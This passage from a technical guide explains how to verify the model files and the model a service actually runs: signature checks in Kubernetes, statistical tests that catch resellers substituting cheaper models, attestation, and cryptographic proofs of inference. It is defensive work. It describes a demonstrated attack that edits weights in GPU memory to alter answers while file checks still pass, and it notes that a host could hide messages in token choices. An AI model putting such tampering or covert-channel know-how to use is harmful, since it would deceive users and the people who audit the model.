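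Enforcing the check can reduce availability, because an intruder who can't get a false model accepted can still keep new servers from starting by damaging the files or deleting the signature. Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off, and for confidential contracts it probably is. The operators should decide beforehand how to handle such an outage, because the quickest workaround, sending contract questions to `general-model`, would also send the contracts outside the company.

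Most refusals will have innocent causes. *Docker Hub Immutable Tags* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a release that went out unsigned by accident. The release program had published the image under its version tags, but it stopped before the signing step when Docker Hub refused one further tag. A cluster that enforces signatures would have refused this genuine image. Old images cause the same problem on a larger scale. About 57% of the images that Kubernetes (2026) examined while speeding up its release tools had no signature, because the project had published them before it started signing.

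The signature may also be unavailable. The Kubernetes project used to copy its signatures to 22 regional stores and now serves them all from one region of Google's cloud (Kubernetes, 2026). If that region goes down, users can still download the images from elsewhere, but they can't verify them. The project accepts the risk because Google's regions rarely fail. Even a working registry can reject requests if a cluster sends too many. Chainguard's *So you want to check image signatures in Kubernetes…?* warns that each new pod can trigger its own signature request, so a modest deployment may reach the registry's limit.

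Such failures don't affect servers that are already running. They cause trouble when the cluster has to replace a server or add more, often because many people are using the assistant. Operators can reduce the risk by storing the signature and verification keys beside the model in the company's own storage. They can then start in warning mode, fix whatever it reports, and turn on enforcement for one team at a time.

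### Changes after the check

The storage initializer checks the files once and leaves them in the shared folder. Another container in the same pod, or a person with permission to run commands inside pods, may be able to write to that folder and replace the weights after the check and before vLLM loads them. Kliukovkin's proposal gives the model server read-only access, which stops the server from changing the files but doesn't stop other containers from doing so. The operators should therefore keep unnecessary containers out of the pod and restrict who can run commands there.

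Image volumes reduce this risk because they are read-only. Modelcars reduce it less because the server reads the model from another running container. In a KServe example, the server's model folder is a link into that container's file system, so a process that can write there can change what the server loads.

If vLLM crashes, Kubernetes normally restarts only that container and doesn't rerun the init containers that check the files. The server then loads whatever files are in the folder, perhaps weeks after the check, which gives an intruder more time to change them. Deleting the pod and creating a new one forces a new check. The model validation operator has a prototype mode in which a second container keeps checking the files while the server runs.

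Copies already stored on a machine may never be checked. According to its documentation, Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes clusters, verifies an image's signature only when it downloads the image, not when the image is already in the local store. If the company turns on a signature policy today, an unsigned image downloaded last month can keep running. Talos adds the label `talos.dev/verified` to images that have passed, so the operators can look for images without it.

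KServe's *Announcing* (2024) introduced a cache that keeps downloaded models on each machine. With such a cache, a program that remembers earlier checks should store each result under the files' digest. If it stored the result under the address, it would accept a new version of `main` because it had approved the old one.

An unchanged file doesn't guarantee unchanged weights, because the server works from a copy in GPU memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, altered that copy in a laboratory demonstration. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes a small, targeted change to one table of weights to change a model's answers about a particular subject. A malicious Python library waited until the serving program had loaded the model and switched it to answering mode, then edited the weights directly on the GPU. The model then gave a different answer to the same question,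 but the file on disk stayed the same, so a digest check would have passed before and after the attack.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells monitoring software for GPUs, and they tested the attack on a small model that could answer only a handful of questions. The attack also requires malicious code inside the serving program, which could instead copy the contracts or rewrite the answers directly. The best defense for the company serving the model is to keep that code out by pinning and checking the packages in its vLLM image. One of the malicious LiteLLM releases from March contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, before the application's own code, so a package can do harm even if the application never uses it.

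Hashing the weights in GPU memory, as *Sentry* does, could reveal such an edit, but only if it happens after the edit and the malicious library can't interfere with it. Stealthium's product instead traces each piece of GPU work back to the Python code that started it. The company's method for detecting changed weights is still a research project.

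## Test which model a remote service is running

The customer of a remote service can examine only the text of its answers. Suppose the platform team could cut the cost of answering ordinary staff questions by using `reader-8b` through a hosting company's API or buying discounted access to Claude from a reseller. Either seller could raise its profit by sending requests to a cheaper model and charging for the one the customer requested.

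Answers also vary when a host runs the model it advertises. A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the same server rarely writes the same long answer twice. Hosts choose their own default temperature, the setting that controls how random those picks are. Some add a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the user's question, and some quantize the weights. APIs for the same model differ in other ways too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists faults such as unsupported settings, wrong status codes and empty error messages.

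A dishonest seller may also use the cheaper model for only some requests. A test then has to detect a few answers from that model among many from the right one, without mistaking an unfamiliar configuration of the right model for a different model. Such a test is judged by its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it flags an honest service, and its power, which is the chance that it flags a dishonest one.

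### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin check whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. For the hosted `reader-8b`, the test would go like this:

1. The team collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the host, and as many from its own copy of the model.
2. For every two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same character.
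3. The program averages this similarity within the host's answers, within the company's answers, and between the two sets.
4. It calculates *D* = (similarity within one set) + (similarity within the other) − 2 × (similarity between them).
5. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates *D* each time. If the real *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

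If the three similarities were 0.30, 0.42 and 0.25, *D* would be 0.30 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.22. For two sets from the same source, *D* would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that someone had quantized or watermarked. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and still found that 11 endpoints differed from Meta's release. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimizations that change a model's answers. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.)

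The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers to the same prompt were unusually similar to one another, which a lower temperature could have caused, so the difference doesn't show that Perplexity was serving another model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester's own copy of the model writes many answers to the same prompt, say 100. At each position in an answer, that copy also ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer full of unlikely tokens scores high.

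The tester then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its position is 0.83. If both copies are the same model, the positions spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If the service runs a quantized or different model, they bunch together. With the same number of API requests, this test had more power than Gao and colleagues' method in all of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. It works only for open-weight models, because the tester needs a local copy to compute the positions.

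### Recognizing a model by its habits

When asked for a random number, a model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. A tester can use such patterns to identify a model whose weights are secret, as long as they can also query it through a trusted service, such as Anthropic's own API for Claude.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap test based on this idea. It uses five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the trusted API and records how often each answer appears. To audit a reseller, the tester then collects 50 answers to each prompt, which takes 250 requests in total. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts for each prompt, and a formula combines the five results so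 that a large difference on one prompt can be enough to flag the reseller.

Miao and colleagues compared 16 models in 240 pairs, with each model posing as each of the others. For each of the four models whose accuracy they report by sample size, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 50 answers per prompt. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stored reference cost $0.96 and each audit about five cents.

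The test was much less reliable when the researchers kept the right model but changed its settings. A neutral system prompt, or a limit of 16 or 32 tokens per answer instead of 1,024, made the test reject the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. Instructions such as answering in lowercase made it reject a genuine DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time. A reseller that adds a harmless instruction to every request could therefore fail the test while serving the right model.

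*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test that also estimates how many of the answers come from a substitute. The tester first asks a trusted endpoint and a library of possible substitutes for coin flips, digits and short random strings, and trains a classifier to tell their answers apart. The tester then runs a small pilot to work out how many requests the audit will need, and fixes that number before contacting the suspect service.

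During the audit, the program counts the answers that look untypical of the claimed model. Some honest answers do as well, so the estimated share of substituted requests is

ε = (*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*),

where *f* is the share of untypical answers in the audit, *a* is the share for the genuine model and *q* the share for the substitute. If 2% of genuine answers and 60% of the substitute's look untypical, and the audit finds 13.6%, then ε = 0.116 / 0.58, or 20%.

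When a substitute model answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected it with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. That average leaves out pairs of models whose answers were too similar for the method to tell apart. For substitutes in the library, IRIS estimated the share of requests they answered to within 0.04.

IRIS also flagged as different 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software. A customer who only wants to know whether the host uses the right weights might well consider many of those 14 results false alarms.

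### Scoring how surprising each answer is

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from a difference between honest changes and substitution. A new temperature or system prompt shifts all the answers a little, whereas a substitute that handles one request in ten produces a few very odd answers and leaves the rest alone. Their test measures the overall shift, removes it, and counts the odd answers that remain:

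1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. A local copy of the claimed model reads each answer and calculates how surprising every token is. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability.
3. The program subtracts the surprise that the model would expect on average at each position, adds up the differences, and divides by their typical spread. If *s* is a token's surprise, *H* the expected surprise and *σ*² its variance, the answer's score is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²).
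4. It repeats this for temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the honest shift.
5. It counts the answers whose score is still above 3 and flags the service if there are too many.

The tester also uses the local copy to set a limit on the number of these answers. The tester runs it in 16 to 19 honest configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and levels of precision. For each configuration, the program finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within, and the limit is the highest of these counts. In the four versions of the experiment, it was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

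Mei and colleagues evaluated the test with 143,955 responses, most of them bought through OpenRouter from independent providers of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. On 26 endpoints that they judged honest from the providers' documentation and a short check of the settings, the false-alarm rate was never higher than 0.069. If one of those endpoints was secretly running a different model, its low rate would mean that the test had failed to detect the substitution.

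To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitutes with genuine ones from their local copy. The table shows the power with 200 requests when the substitute wrote 10% of the answers. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
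| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In the two of these with short answers, doubling the number of requests raised power to 0.62 and 0.71. In the third, with long answers from the developer's platform, power stayed at or below 0.07 for every sample size and share of substituted answers. A host that never upgraded from the old release could therefore be hard to detect.

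The older tests, Gao and colleagues' and the rank-based one, did worse. With the same honest configurations taken into account, neither had any power to detect 10% substitution by the main substitute models in the short-answer experiments. API-TAIL's developers ran this comparison themselves and at first allowed Gao and colleagues' test only two answers per prompt, but a separate run on Qwen with the usual ten gave the same result.

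An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took up to eight minutes on one GPU. The requirement that is harder to meet is having the weights, since the tester has to be able to run the claimed model. Token probabilities reported by the service can't replace the weights. Many APIs return only text, and a provider can stop reporting probabilities when it releases a new model. Others report only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but the tokens that reveal a substituted model often fall outside the top 20. When Mei and colleagues limited their scoring to the top 20, the test's power for long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

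API-TAIL can also flag services that disclose what they do. One Qwen provider documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. On short answers, the test rarely flagged providers that use 4-bit weights, but on long Gemma answers it flagged them in 2% to 53% of audits. Some of those providers also ignored the requested temperature, which may explain part of the range.

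### When a permitted setting looks like another model

Configuration changes are a bigger problem for coding agents, programs that use a model to edit and test software. The agent's provider controls the system prompt and may turn reasoning on or off. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, ran six existing tests on a service that did use the model it claimed, Qwen3.5-27B. When the service turned reasoning off, Gao and colleagues' test, the rank-based test and IRIS wrongly flagged it as running a different model in every audit.

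When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with only the default configuration, the false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% with one batch of coding tasks to 37.0% with four. More data helps a test detect any real difference, including one that the provider is entitled to introduce.

CertClaim therefore begins with a list of six to nine configurations that the provider may use. The tester runs coding tasks on the claimed model in each configuration, then gives the suspect service tasks of the same kind. The evidence includes how the agent moves between reading, editing and testing, how many requests it makes, and how the model answers separate probes. CertClaim rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration on the list explains all the evidence. Without the requirement that one configuration explain everything, a 4-bit copy could pass by matching one configuration in how it works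 and another in its probe answers.

Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on eight claimed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, agent program and task collection. The false-alarm rate was not clearly above the intended 5% in any combination. Given one honest and one dishonest service, CertClaim ranked the dishonest one as more suspicious about 99% of the time, while no older test did so more than 77% of the time. When a substitute model handled about a quarter of the traffic, one batch of tasks was enough to detect it in 71% to 100% of audits, depending on the claimed model.

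The test was weakest against blends, which average the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model. The result also depends on which configurations are on the list, so an honest provider can fail if its configuration was left out.

The tests differ most in what the tester needs for comparison:

| Test | Answers from the service | Reference | Possible for Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|
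| Model Equality Testing | About 10 to each of 20–25 prompts | Answers from the weights or a trusted endpoint | Yes |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 to each prompt | The weights | No |
| API-TAIL | 1 to each of 200 prompts | The weights | No |
| Miao and colleagues' test | 50 to each of 5 prompts | 5,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint | Yes |
| IRIS | As many as the pilot indicates | A trusted endpoint and likely substitutes | Yes |
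| CertClaim | Coding tasks and separate probes | The claimed model in each permitted configuration | Yes |

The company has the weights of `reader-8b`, so API-TAIL suits the first offer. For the Claude reseller, the company could use Miao and colleagues' test with Anthropic's API as the reference. The same comparison would show whether the company's own gateway sends requests where it should. Anthropic's API has no independent reference, so the company could only compare the API's answers with earlier ones.

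### What researchers found at resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them, and don't say where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

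They tested eight models at three of the services, 24 endpoints in total. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends carefully chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. For 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but were unusually far from it.

On test endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest endpoints, so 11 flags are strong evidence that something was wrong at these services. The names of the supposed substitutes are less reliable. In two of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller would have little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer ordered.

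The most striking match is also doubtful. Two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but LLMmap identified both as GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of them. The two services probably differed from OpenAI's in some way, but GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have produced their answers.

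A service that passed this test could still perform worse than the official API. LLMmap recognized Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The more expensive endpoints were no closer to the originals. Customers should also run some of their own tasks on both the service and the official API and compare the scores.

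The 45.83% figure applies to three popular shadow services in late 2025. The study left out gateways that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter. But Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, recorded silent downgrades, switched models and billing errors at commercial gateways too.

### How many requests an audit needs

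If a substitute answers a share *p* of requests at random, the chance that *n* requests include at least one of its answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

For *p* = 10% and *n* = 44, this is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%. The number rises quickly as the share falls:

| Share of requests substituted | Requests for a 99% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |

These are minimums, because the tester still has to recognize the substituted answer. One odd answer is weak evidence when the genuine model also produces a few. In the short-answer Qwen experiment, API-TAIL raised the alarm only when at least eight of 200 answers were odd. A substitute that handles 10% of requests writes about 20 of those answers, so roughly a third or more of them have to stand out. With 100 requests, more than twice the 44 in the table, the test detected Qwen3.6-27B from the outside provider 19%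 of the time.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of reaching the substitute. A host might use a cheaper model only when its servers are busy, in which case an audit at three in the morning would miss it. The team should spread its requests over the working day, when staff use the assistant.

### What weekly audits do to false alarms

If the platform team audits an honest host every week using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The team should expect two or three false alarms a year with one honest host, and about 13 with five.

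The team could run a second audit with new prompts whenever the first one fails, and act only if both fail. If the two results are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25% a week, and the chance of a false alarm over the year falls to about 12%. Requiring two failures also makes real substitution harder to catch, because a test with a power of 0.69 would detect it twice in a row only 48% of the time. But if the substitution continues for four weeks, the team has a 92% chance of catching it.

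Repeating the audit removes only the alarms caused by chance. If the host has added a system prompt, for example, later audits will probably fail too, and the team needs to find out what changed.

### What a failed test justifies

A failed test is evidence that the service's answers differ from the reference by more than chance. The probability that the service substituted the model also depends on how common substitution is among similar sellers. Suppose 5% of ordinary hosts substitute models, and the test has a power of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 hosts, it would flag about 35 of the 50 that substitute models and 48 of the 950 that don't, so most flagged hosts would be honest. If 45% of sellers substituted models, as the worst reading of the shadow API study suggests, about 92% of those flagged would be substituting models.

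Before accusing `reader-8b`'s host, the team should rule out simpler explanations. It can check the host's documentation for quantization or a system prompt, check the team's logs for a disclosed fallback, and run the test on the team's own cluster the same day. If the cluster fails too, the problem is in the reference or the test. If none of these checks explains the failure, the team should send the host its prompts, the raw answers, the times and the settings, and ask for an explanation.

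Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" only when a service sells one model and its answers match a specific other one, and even then they don't claim to know what the operator intended. The company can act on less evidence. If the host's answers are worse than those from the cluster and the host can't explain why, the company has enough reason to cancel, whether or not anyone cheated.

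A pass applies only to the prompts and hours of one audit, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call it "absence of evidence of substitution rather than proof of authenticity". A provider determined to cheat can evade tests of this kind.

Tests can be stronger if the provider cooperates. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose that an outside auditor prepare a secret set of words for each model. A small adapter makes the model use those words slightly more often in the summary of its reasoning, and the auditor checks the summaries for them. This shows which model wrote the summary, but a different model could still have written the answer. Ruling that out requires evidence from the hardware that runs the model.

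## Obtain hardware or cryptographic proof of the running model

A provider can pass a test of its answers by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the right model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined this and other ways to cheat and concluded that customers have no software method that reliably catches a determined provider. They found that the most robust alternative is hardware that can show what a machine loaded.

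In confidential computing, a processor encrypts and isolates the memory of a running system so that even the machine's operator can't read or change it. These processors also support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report about the software it loaded and a remote customer checks the report.

### The attestation exchange

Suppose the host runs `reader-8b` in a confidential virtual machine. Before the document assistant sends a question, its client checks the machine:

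1. The client sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The machine supplies its measurements. It hashed each piece of software before starting it and added the hash to a register *R* with the rule *R*_new = H(*R*_old, H(software)). Programs can add to the register but can't overwrite it, so its final value depends on every piece and on their order.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and the machine's public key for encrypted connections. The GPU supplies a signed report of its own.
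4. The client checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with a list of accepted values.
5. If everything matches, the client encrypts its question with the machine's public key.

Without the nonce, the host could record a good report and resend it after changing the software. Without the public key, the host could forward the client's nonce to an honest machine, return that machine's report, and answer the question on a different machine. The client runs the exchange on every new connection, so there is no separate audit for the host to recognize.

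### Put the manifest digest in the measurement

The attestation report covers the software the machine loaded at launch, usually the operating system and vLLM. The machine often downloads the weights later. If nothing ties them to the measurement, the report proves only that genuine hardware is running a particular version of vLLM, which will serve whatever model the host gives it.

The host can close this gap by writing the digest of the lab's manifest into the virtual machine's image, along with a startup program that refuses files that don't match the manifest. Changing the digest would then change the measurement. Alternatively, the startup program can hash the downloaded files and add the manifest digest to a register before vLLM starts. The client then compares that register with the digest it expects for `reader-8b`.

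| What the host does | Report without the manifest digest | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serves `reader-8b` | Accepted | Accepted |
| Serves a smaller model with the same vLLM | Accepted | Refused |
| Replaces the chat template | Accepted | Refused |
| Changes vLLM so that it rewrites answers | Refused | Refused |

The company also needs a reason to put a measurement on its accepted list, since the value is only a long number. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a way to distribute model hashes. Ideally, the company can rebuild the host's image from source code and get the same measurement. It should also check that the image doesn't let the host's staff log in and replace files after startup.

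Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the GPU, which could bring this check closer to the calculation. However, they list hardware attestation as a future feature of their system because it depends on Intel technology that links a confidential virtual machine directly to a GPU.

### Systems in use and what they cost

Apple uses remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records its production software in a public log, and the phone encrypts each request only for servers whose software measurements appear in that log. Apple could still publish a harmful release, but there would be a public record of it.

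For other models, the usual combination is a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it leaves the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. In 2025, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in confidential mode for production use. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services for confidential language models on such hardware.

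Cai and colleagues measured the cost on an H100 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about the size of `reader-8b`. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested NVIDIA's B200 with SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM:

| Setup | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, one request at a time | 15.4% | Cai and colleagues |
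| One H100, 64 requests at once | 2.9% | Cai and colleagues |
| One B200, standard SGLang | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched SGLang with grouped commands | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, same model | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

The large slowdown comes from communication, because the serving program sends the GPU many small commands for each token and encryption adds at least 12 microseconds to each command. In a test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the commands once and sent them as a group, the factor fell to 1.04. A host that quotes a 35% surcharge for confidential serving may therefore only need to change its settings to lower it.

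Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and write that NVIDIA independently reports similarly low overhead. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection withstands attack.

### What attestation leaves to trust

Cai and colleagues describe attestation as moving the customer's trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's chips, firmware and signing keys. An intruder may also exploit a flaw in the accepted software after launch without changing the measurements.

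Physical attacks are a particular problem here because the host, whom the company is trying to check, owns the building and the machines. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what the H100's confidential mode protects against. In October 2025, academic researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server puts a probe between its processor and its memory. The researchers recovered keys that sign attestation reports and could then forge reports. A large cloud provider with guarded buildings is less likely to allow this than an unknown reseller, so the company should consider who operates the machine even when the report is valid.

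Providers can use the same exchange to protect themselves. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a key server releases keys only to machines with the right measurements. They called it "just a sketch". The design lets a provider keep control of its own machines, but doesn't by itself give customers a report to check.

### Recompute a sample of the answers

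The company has the weights of `reader-8b`, so it can repeat some of the host's work on its own cluster. But two machines that both run the model correctly may get different results, because GPUs add numbers in different orders and the order affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Such a difference can occasionally change a token, and every later token then depends on the changed one.

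*DiFR* (2025) reduces uncertainty by having the host and the checker use the same random seed. Suppose the model gives "contract" a probability of 0.60, "agreement" 0.30 and "deal" 0.10, and the seed produces the number 0.72. In a simple sampling method, "agreement" covers the range from 0.60 to 0.90, so it has to be the next token. Without the seed, any of the three words would be plausible. A rounding difference changes the token only if the random number is almost exactly on a boundary between ranges, so an honest host will rarely disagree with the checker.

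DiFR distinguished 4-bit copies from the original model using 300 tokens of output. A random sample from a 4-bit copy looked more suspicious than one from the original more than 99.9% of the time. If the host also sends a compressed record of the model's intermediate values, two tokens are enough.

This makes small audits much more useful than statistical tests without a seed. The company can recognize a single substituted answer with little doubt, so 44 requests are nearly enough to catch a substitute that handles 10% of them. Checking 1% of answers adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to generate them, and often less, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The host must use the agreed seed and disclose its sampling method and settings.

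Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, warns that if a checker tolerates small differences, a dishonest host could hide messages in its choice of tokens, change the serving software, or run unreported work in the same batch. Cankaya shows that a checker can often reproduce every bit if the host records enough about its software, hardware and batches. The checker doesn't need the same GPU, because software can imitate another GPU model's rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) has the same aim, for auditors who want to repeat GPU calculations on an ordinary processor. *EigenAI* (2026) instead makes the service deterministic, so two honest runs give identical results and a simple comparison settles a dispute.

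The company can't use any of this to check Claude, because the recomputation requires Claude's weights. Anthropic, or an auditor with access to the weights, could do it.

### Prove the calculation

A cryptographic proof lets the company check an answer without the weights or any trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights *W*. For a prompt *x* and a random seed *r*, it then returns the answer *y* with a proof that

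*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *F* is the complete calculation, including the choice of each token.

Checking must take much less work than repeating the calculation. A classic method for matrices, the tables of numbers that make up most of a language model, shows how this is possible. To check the claim that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *v* and tests whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

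This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. A wrong *C* passes only if the error becomes zero when multiplied by *v*, which is very unlikely when the verifier picks the entries of *v* at random from a large set of numbers. Modern proof systems use similar random checks for every step of the model, and combine them so that the verifier doesn't need the matrices.

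*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes such a system. It replaces the usual floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers so that every result is exact. The proof uses remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion, but different numbers can leave the same remainder. With the prime 7, for example, 12 and 5 both leave 5, so a system that checked only remainders would accept 3 × 4 = 5. Sable therefore also proves that the numbers stay within a range where no two values share a remainder.

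On one GPU, Sable generated a proof for a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. If the document assistant handled a thousand such requests a day, the proofs would cost $64 and take up about 140 GB each day.

The host would also have to serve the whole-number version of the model. On ordinary text, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the original. The company would need to test it as a separate model. The proofs also leak information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. This leak is harmless for `reader-8b`, which anyone can download, but it rules out using Sable in its current form for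 Claude.

Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, proves which model ran while hiding its weights. One reason to want such proofs, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is that a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses 16.15 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead of proving at 70 to 95 times the ordinary calculation.

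Proofs cover far larger models than they did a year or two ago:

| System | Year | Parameters | Reported proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) |
| zkPyTorch | 2025 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| Sable | 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds of GPU time for 1,024 tokens | Solberg |

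The times aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the one token that follows it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply to a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply the provider has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Sable checks the sampling and where the reply ends.

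Methods that need less computation give less certainty. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers, and its largest test was a single run of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values, then reveal a few that the verifier picks at random. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. A sampled check can miss a change that affects only a few values. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits only a small fraction of requests. It also aims to catch providers that charge for more tokens than they used, which customers can't detect from the text.

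Even a perfect proof shows only that the answer came from the weights the provider committed to. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from a public model, so the company could confirm that it belongs to `reader-8b`. For a secret model, the customer has to trust the provider's claim that the committed weights are Claude.

### Sign each response

A provider could also sign every answer, which needs no special hardware and almost no computing. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a format for this. For an answer from `reader-8b`, the signed record would contain:

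```
output_hash:      SHA-256 of the answer
request_hash:     SHA-256 of the prompt
model_id:         reader-8b
weight_hash:      DIGEST-WEIGHTS
deployment_id:    the host's name for this installation
nonce:            a value used only once
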